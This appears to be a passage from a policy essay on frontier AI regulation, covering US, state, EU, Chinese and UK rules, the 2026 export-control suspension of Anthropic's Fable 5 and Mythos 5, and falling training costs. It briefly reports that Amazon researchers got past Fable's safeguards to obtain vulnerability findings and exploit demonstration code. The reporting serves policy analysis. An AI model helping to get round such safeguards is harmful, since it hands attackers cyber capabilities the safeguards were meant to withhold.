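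The US federal government briefly had its own rule for frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to report their training plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

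After reporting, a company could continue training without waiting for a reply. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president collect information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but did not finalize it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the imagined company no longer has this federal reporting duty.

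With no federal rule, the main dispute has been whether states should be allowed their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that developers could not be expected to follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican state officials, replied that Congress was removing the states' protections without replacing them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

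Trump made another attempt to limit state AI laws on 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. It also called for a legislative proposal to override state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026.

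An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a company covered by California's rules must obey them unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Bills now before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, would override some state rules. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. Lawyers have suggested that the government or a developer could challenge the act for forcing companies to speak, which the First Amendment restricts, or for burdening trade between states.

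### Britain, and the law that applies to everyone

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. Its AI Security Institute tests many leading models before release, by agreement with the developers. A developer can decline, and the institute cannot stop it from releasing the model.

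In Britain, as elsewhere, the company would still have to follow laws not written for AI. Data-protection law may apply before training, as it has in the EU since 2018, and copyright law may too. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. That is 25 times the largest fine the imagined company would face under the EU's rules for models, which suggests that general laws can deter developers more strongly than laws written for AI. But the claim was about the authors' property, not about whether the models were dangerous.

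Consumer-protection law forbids the company to mislead customers about what its model can do or how safe it is. Product-liability law may make it pay for injuries the model causes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, and treated its app as a product for that purpose. The parties later settled, so the case did not establish whether the app was defective. In Europe, a new EU directive expressly defines software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

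The table leaves out these general laws and shows only the duties the company would have because it develops or offers an advanced model.

| Place | Before or during training | Before or at release | After release | Is consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 FLOP; assess and reduce risks | Evaluate the model, complete documentation, publish a training-data summary, appoint a representative | Report serious incidents, answer requests for information, keep managing risks | No, but the Commission can seek a recall |
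| China | Use lawful training data if planning a public service | Security assessment and filing for a public service | Monitor content, deal with illegal output | Yes, in practice, to open a public service |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on risks from internal use | Publish a transparency report and a training-data summary | Report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
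| New York | Register; from January 2027, publish and follow a safety framework | From January 2027, publish a transparency report | From January 2027, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| US federal government | None since January 2025 | None | None | No |
| United Kingdom | None | None; testing is voluntary | None | No |

### Is it true that AI is unregulated?

Laws apply to AI companies in all these places, and already did in 2018. By then the GDPR was in force and IDx had needed the FDA's consent. Tegmark is wrong to call the industry "completely unregulated" if he means that no law applies to it.

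The narrower claim, that no law regulates the building of models itself, was broadly true of general-purpose models between 2017 and 2020. It stopped being true in China by August 2023, in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. The EU has been able to enforce its duties with fines only since August 2026. South Korea has also had safety rules for models above a compute threshold since January 2026. The claim is still true in Britain, and it is true again of the US federal government, which for about a year required developers to report large training runs. Ramzanali and Lenhart's complaint that Washington relies on laws written for other purposes is therefore fair, and the use of export law against Anthropic in June 2026 is a good example. The complaint does not apply to the United States as a whole, because California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters,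 now regulates model development.

Developers do not need permission to train a general-purpose model, and never have, with a partial exception for personal data in Europe. Since August 2023, China has required permission to release a model as a public service. The EU, the United States and Britain do not require permission for release unless the developer sells the model for a use that already needs approval, such as diagnosing disease.

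The EU's recall power makes this less clear-cut, if *Certified Safe* is right that a power to recall comes close to approval regulation. The Commission's power is broader than the one in the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't require an imminent catastrophe. But the Commission has never used it, and a developer can still release an untested model whenever it chooses, leaving the Commission to find any problem afterward. New York now requires large AI developers to register and pay a fee, but they don't have to wait for an inspection before releasing a model.

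## What happened when the US government stopped a model without a licensing law?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. No American law had required Anthropic to get permission before it released the models three days earlier. The department based its order on export law and lifted it after 18 days. By then the White House had spent several weeks trying to influence who could use Anthropic's models, at first only by asking.

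### A request with no law behind it

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software by itself. It considered the model too dangerous for the public and gave it to a few dozen organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them defend their systems. By the end of the month it wanted to add about 70 more, and the White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House objected because officials feared the model's abilities would reach the wrong people and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. Anthropic rejected the second reason, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)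 said that "compute is not a constraint".

No statute gave the White House the power to block the expansion, and no published threshold explained why 50 organisations were acceptable and 120 were not. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic could have ignored the request. But the company was already fighting the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it tried to restrict military uses of its models, and it had good reason to avoid a second dispute. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The comparison to licensing is loose, since nobody could have fined Anthropic for going ahead. Anthropic said on 2 June that it had added 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding (Fortune, 2026). It had been discussing new users with the government, so officials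 may have dropped their objection by then.

### An executive order that ruled out licensing

Meanwhile the White House was drafting a formal review process. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a draft executive order under which developers could volunteer their models for government review, with a 90-day window before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on an industry fear that voluntary review would become licensing in practice and help China catch up.

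Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It cuts the window to a maximum of 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer can then give the government early access to such a model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to those partners, which may come before the public release, though news reports often count from the public release.

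The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves government departments' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme misses any developer that declines to take part. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, so a developer with a model ready in June had no settled procedure to follow.

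### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with safeguards that block requests for help with cyberattacks, as well as many harmless requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

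The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans as well, although the order did not cover them. Its older models stayed available.

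Customers had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that their own software might automatically send requests to a controlled model on behalf of foreign staff.

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

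*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as Sacks gave it. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that when Kessler was asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

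Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. In its view, the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. After reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, it published more detail on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including a small one of its own and two from OpenAI, could write the same demonstration code. Its first statement had not mentioned that code.

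These are a company's tests of its own product, but they are specific, and the public statements by Sacks and Kessler contain nothing comparable. If the results are right, the technique gave an attacker very little that other models didn't already offer. The tests can't show whether someone could have developed the technique further to reach the more dangerous abilities that Fable shares with Mythos 5, though Anthropic says it exposed none of them.

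### How a private letter can create a licence requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, normally controls US exports through a published list of goods, software and technology and the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. In June 2026 the list had no entry in force for general-purpose models. The Biden administration had added model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule that May.

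BIS can also write to a single company to say that certain transactions now need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect as soon as BIS informs the company, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new regulation, and the letter stays confidential unless somebody releases it. BIS has used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that BIS does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments for these letters, though all three review ordinary licence applications.

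Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

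The first ground fits the order badly, because the regulation concerns particular countries and the order covered foreigners from every country, so Canadians needed a licence just as Russians did. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

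The second ground also raises a question about procedure. On 18 June four members of the House, two Republicans and two Democrats, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask whether the department had gone through the consultation and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One of them, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later. Kessler's later answer about "is informed" letters did not really address their question, because he explained who must approve a letter, while the Act's requirement concerns how the department identifies a technology.

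### Is using a model an export?

Even with a valid ground, BIS can require a licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer. Sending model weights to a data centre in Paris would clearly be an export. US law also recognises a "deemed export", which can happen without anything leaving the country. For example, if an employer in Chicago gives controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents.

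But a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a chatbot's user probably receives neither. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that treating this exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also concluded that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

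The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. On that view, a patient user can obtain much of the technology without seeing the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the export rules don't treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export.

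Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government and thought there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order. He considered weights the easiest thing to control, but a control on weights alone would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, not its customers. He suggested that the model's answers might also count as technology, since the rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. If Fable's filters could not reliably stop those answers, the government could argue for cutting off every foreign user as a precaution.

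The two views are closer than they first appear, because Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use of a model is an export. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess at the department's reasoning. The letter restricted the models themselves. It did not mention their answers or name any controlled item that the answers might help to build, which weakens his theory considerably. The order probably had a strong legal basis for foreign employees who handled the weights, and a weak one for the far larger number of people who only asked the model questions.

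Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate.

### How the restrictions ended, and what OpenAI agreed to

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the company no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, so nobody could use it for another four days, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

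Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led to the order.

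Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will set aside computing power for government testing of these models, and it will quickly tell officials about serious ways to get around its safeguards. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had mentioned a commitment to work with the government on releases. The order that stopped the model therefore gave the government some of the cooperation that the executive order had invited but not required.

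OpenAI agreed to limit a release without being ordered to. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would start with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said general release would follow in the coming weeks.

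OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's position. But OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market, and complained that such reviews were not sustainable. HSF Kramer, a law firm, questions how voluntary any such review can be while the threat of export controls remains. In July Kessler more or less confirmed the threat. According to S&P Global, he told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers bypassed the executive order's process, and that the industry now knew this.

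### How would a statutory licence have differed?

Unlike a typical licence applicant, Anthropic could not read the standard it had to meet, because the Commerce Department had never published how well a model's safeguards must work or what would persuade it to lift the order. The four House members asked about both. Anthropic argued that if one narrow failure justified a recall, no developer could release anything, because nobody can yet build a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that such a standard is unattainable.

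A statute would not automatically contain a better test, and even *Certified Safe* leaves most of its requirements unwritten. But whoever drafted the rules would have to separate minor failures from serious ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring each failure by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the system. By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on at least the first criterion.

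The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Sacks says the administration first asked the company to fix the problem. Anthropic says the letter came without details of the concern, and HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. A licensing law might allow equally sudden action in an emergency, as the FRONTIER Act would. But that bill would let a company ask for a hearing and would limit how long an order could last, whereas the 12 June order had no end date.

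Anthropic had much weaker rights of appeal than a company that the FDA turns down, which can ask for a hearing and then go to court. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the statute that courts usually use to review agency actions, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it misjudged the evidence.

Equal treatment is perhaps the most serious problem. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything the Amazon report had found in Fable, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had already expelled Anthropic from the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, which is a reason to treat the underlying model differently. But without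 published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the order was motivated by security or by hostility to the company. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained at the July hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

A licence might not have prevented the episode. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards before the launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a new problem within three days. An authority that approved Fable on 9 June would have faced the same decision on 12 June, so any licensing law would also need a power to suspend a model after release. The letter had the advantage of letting the government act within days of learning about the problem, under a law that Congress had passed years before Fable existed.

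In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier that month, Dario Amodei had called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Kessler saw less need for a new law and told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

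### The White House accord

The administration's next step was another voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls over their work, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

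Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dismissed its auditor would violate the accord but no law, unless a state or foreign rule required the same audit. None of the reported commitments requires a company to get the government's consent before it trains or releases a model. The accord also does not limit the Commerce Department, which could send any of the six companies a letter like the one Anthropic received.

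## Is it getting easier to build an advanced model?

In 2019 two master's students copied GPT-2 with about $50,000 of donated computing power. The same sum today would buy a model far better than GPT-2, but nowhere near a leading one. Building a leading model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Supporters of licensing tend to mention the rising cost of leading, because it means there are few companies to license, while opponents tend to mention the falling cost of catching up, because it means a licence can't contain an ability for long.

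### The rising price of leading

OpenAI's original training run for GPT-2 cost about $43,000. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) says that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, training costs grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

The number of operations used in training has grown faster than the cost, because chips have improved. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to an estimate cited in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Growth has since slowed, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) still puts it at 4.1-fold a year for notable models. By the end of 2025, at least a few models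 had probably been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Developers also need data centres. Anthropic has committed $518 billion to computing infrastructure, roughly 5,000 times the reported cost of training GPT-4. Much of that capacity will serve customers or run experiments rather than train a single model, but a company without similar capacity would struggle to keep up.

The best models have become more expensive to run as well. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the price of running frontier models on standard tests was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. The models were getting bigger, and newer ones write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

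### Why the same ability gets cheaper

Part of the fall comes from better chips. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning processors doubled about every two years. That alone cuts the price of a fixed training run by about 30 per cent a year.

Better algorithms have contributed more. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the number of operations needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, by a factor of 44. Together, cheaper chips and better algorithms cut the cost of training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

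Calling these gains "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because many may come from better data. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho points out that developers used to train on raw web pages but now filter their data heavily, aim it at the tasks they care about and generate some of it with other models.

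Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It works because the stronger model has already done much of the learning, and its answers are cleaner and more informative than ordinary text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the ability of the language model BERT with 40 per cent fewer weights and 3 per cent of the training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distilling frontier models into "mini" versions explains most of the fall in the price of running a model at a given level of ability.

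The 3 per cent figure doesn't include training BERT itself, so distillation saves resources only after somebody has trained the stronger model in full. Distillation also requires access to that model, but a developer that sells its model's answers to the public can't be sure that nobody is training on them.

With such savings, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.788 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. At $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed, V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, data and earlier experiments.

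### One improvement, two effects

It might seem that if training gets cheaper, small developers must gain on large ones. Pilz and colleagues explain why this often doesn't happen. They write a model's performance *p* as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money invested in training, *f*ₕ converts money into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ, at every level of investment.

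If these improvements make every dollar go four times as far, an ability that cost $100 million to train now costs $25 million, so more companies can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a company that spends $1 billion now gets what $4 billion would have bought before, and may reach an ability that nobody has seen yet. Later improvements bring that ability within reach of a mid-sized company and eventually of an individual, but by then the leading company has more advanced ones.

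The pattern has exceptions. If performance hits a ceiling, the leader can't improve further and everyone else catches up. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody has a useful lead in that field. Some dangerous abilities may also never need a large model. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 used in the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help in making biological weapons.

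In other respects, the simple model understates the leaders' advantage, because it assumes that everyone keeps spending the same amount and learns of new techniques at the same time. In practice the leaders have increased their spending fastest and stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in some detail but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's.

The techniques themselves may also favour whoever has the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and all those they tested on a small transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, together cut compute by less than a factor of ten. Switching to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM, saved more as training runs grew. It cut compute by a factor of 7.9 at a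 modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. This switch and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data accounted for 88 per cent of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

If that is right, a small developer that adopts the leaders' methods gets only part of the benefit. However, the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP, 100,000 times as much.

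### How fast is the fall?

For several years, people quoted a factor of 3 a year. That figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Newer estimates are mostly higher, and they differ in ways that matter for licensing.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single ability score for each model. They assumed that ability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

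*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is ability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, so that little except compute differed. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

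exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is *k*, which depends on twelve models from three generations of Llama. The answer would be 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because they wanted to know how much a developer's own compute contributes to a model's ability. A regulator who wants to know how soon others could match a licensed model should include them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tried to measure how quickly others can catch up. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes the development of superintelligence.

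For each of a series of test scores, the MIRI researcher recorded the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. He used the slope of a line through those models to estimate how much the compute needed to reach that score fell each year. The median fall across the scores was a factor of 16, and a weighted average gave nearly 60. As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one did better with about a tenth of the compute.

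But the slopes for individual scores ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 a year, which is a bad sign for the method, as Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, pointed out in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He added that developers increasingly train their models to do well on these tests, and that newer models reach high scores partly by doing more computation when they answer. Even so, Shah agreed that 3 was too low for catching up. For the following year, the MIRI researcher expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall by a factor of 20, and Shah expected a factor of about 13.

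In February 2026, Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, was a factor of 10, though he wrote that it might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". He also conceded that the critic Parker Whitfill had found a potentially devastating flaw in one of Ho's earlier papers, which assumed that all laboratories' algorithms were equally good at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

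Prices offer a separate check, though they reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them. After they also removed the effect of cheaper chips, a factor of about 3 a year remained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, giving most weight to the compute needed to run models, and arrives at a factor of 2.5 a year (0.92 log points). Tadepalli notes that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

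| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute for pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | About 2–5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, without distilled models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, all stages (author's judgement) | 10× | 2–50× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Training compute to catch up, distilled models included | 16× or about 60× (author's judgement: 20×) | 2–200× |
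| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a model | 5–10×, of which about 3× algorithmic | Wide, varies by test |
| Tadepalli | Mainly compute for running a model | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

These estimates are not fully independent, because several use the same Epoch data and Ho worked on three of them. The relevant figure for a licensing law is the rate of catching up, which the evidence suggests is higher than 3 times a year, perhaps between 5 and 20. Small, old models seem to get cheaper more slowly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 for about $73 in early 2026, a fall in cost of nearly 600 times over seven years. That is 2.5 times a year, including the effect of cheaper chips, and it fits the finding that the biggest savings appear at large scale.

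### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today, and that the cost falls by a factor *k* every year. After *t* years it is $100 million divided by *k*^*t*, so it reaches $1 million when *k*^*t* = 100, or

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*k*).

This takes 4.2 years if *k* is 3 and 2.6 years if *k* is 6. The same reasoning applies to compute thresholds. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, a model with the same ability will need 10^25 FLOP after ln(10) / ln(*k*) years.

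| Yearly fall (*k*) | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The value of *k* should differ slightly between the two columns, because cheaper chips reduce the cost of a run but not the number of operations in it. If better algorithms cut the operations by a factor of 6 a year and chips get 1.4 times cheaper each year, the cost falls by a factor of about 8.5 a year and reaches $1 million after 2.2 years instead of 2.6.

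Nobody knows *k* well enough to choose a row with confidence, and it may change. The calculation also covers only compute. A developer must also collect data, pay for failed attempts and hire engineers who know how to run a large training job. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data alone. Someone who copies a published recipe, as the students at Brown did, avoids some of these costs, but the $1 million is still closer to a minimum than to a full budget.

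### What happens to a fixed threshold

A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, such as California's SB 53, covers the developer that first reaches a new ability at that scale. One to two years later, another company may reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute and have no duties under the law. Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models could be as dangerous as large ones, therefore gets stronger the longer a threshold stays in place. The leading developers' training runs also keep growing, so more models exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable.

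Legislators could lower the threshold each year to keep covering a particular ability, but it would soon apply to a great many developers. With *k* at 6, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 5 × 10^23 after three years, which is less than Meta used to train the largest Llama 2 model in 2023. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds could only rise, which makes sense for supervising the few companies at the frontier but not for controlling a specific ability wherever it appears. The EU has more flexibility because it can designate models below its threshold.

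Changes in how developers use compute can also make training compute a misleading measure of a model's ability. Until about 2024, developers improved their models mostly by making pretraining larger. They have since put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program or person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model. GPT-5 was still the more capable model, so a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put them in the wrong order. However, Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

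California's law counts the computation used for reinforcement learning towards a model's total. Computation at the time of use is much harder to count. A model gives better answers when it is allowed to reason for longer, with no change to its weights or training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on a test of graduate-level science was associated with higher spending on running the models. A model below a threshold might therefore match one above it if its user pays for longer reasoning.

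High running costs may not keep such abilities away from criminals, who may need only a few good answers. The MIRI researcher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that running costs do matter for most economically useful work.

None of this makes compute useless as a trigger for closer examination, but any fixed number needs regular review.

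### Do falling costs make licensing unworkable?

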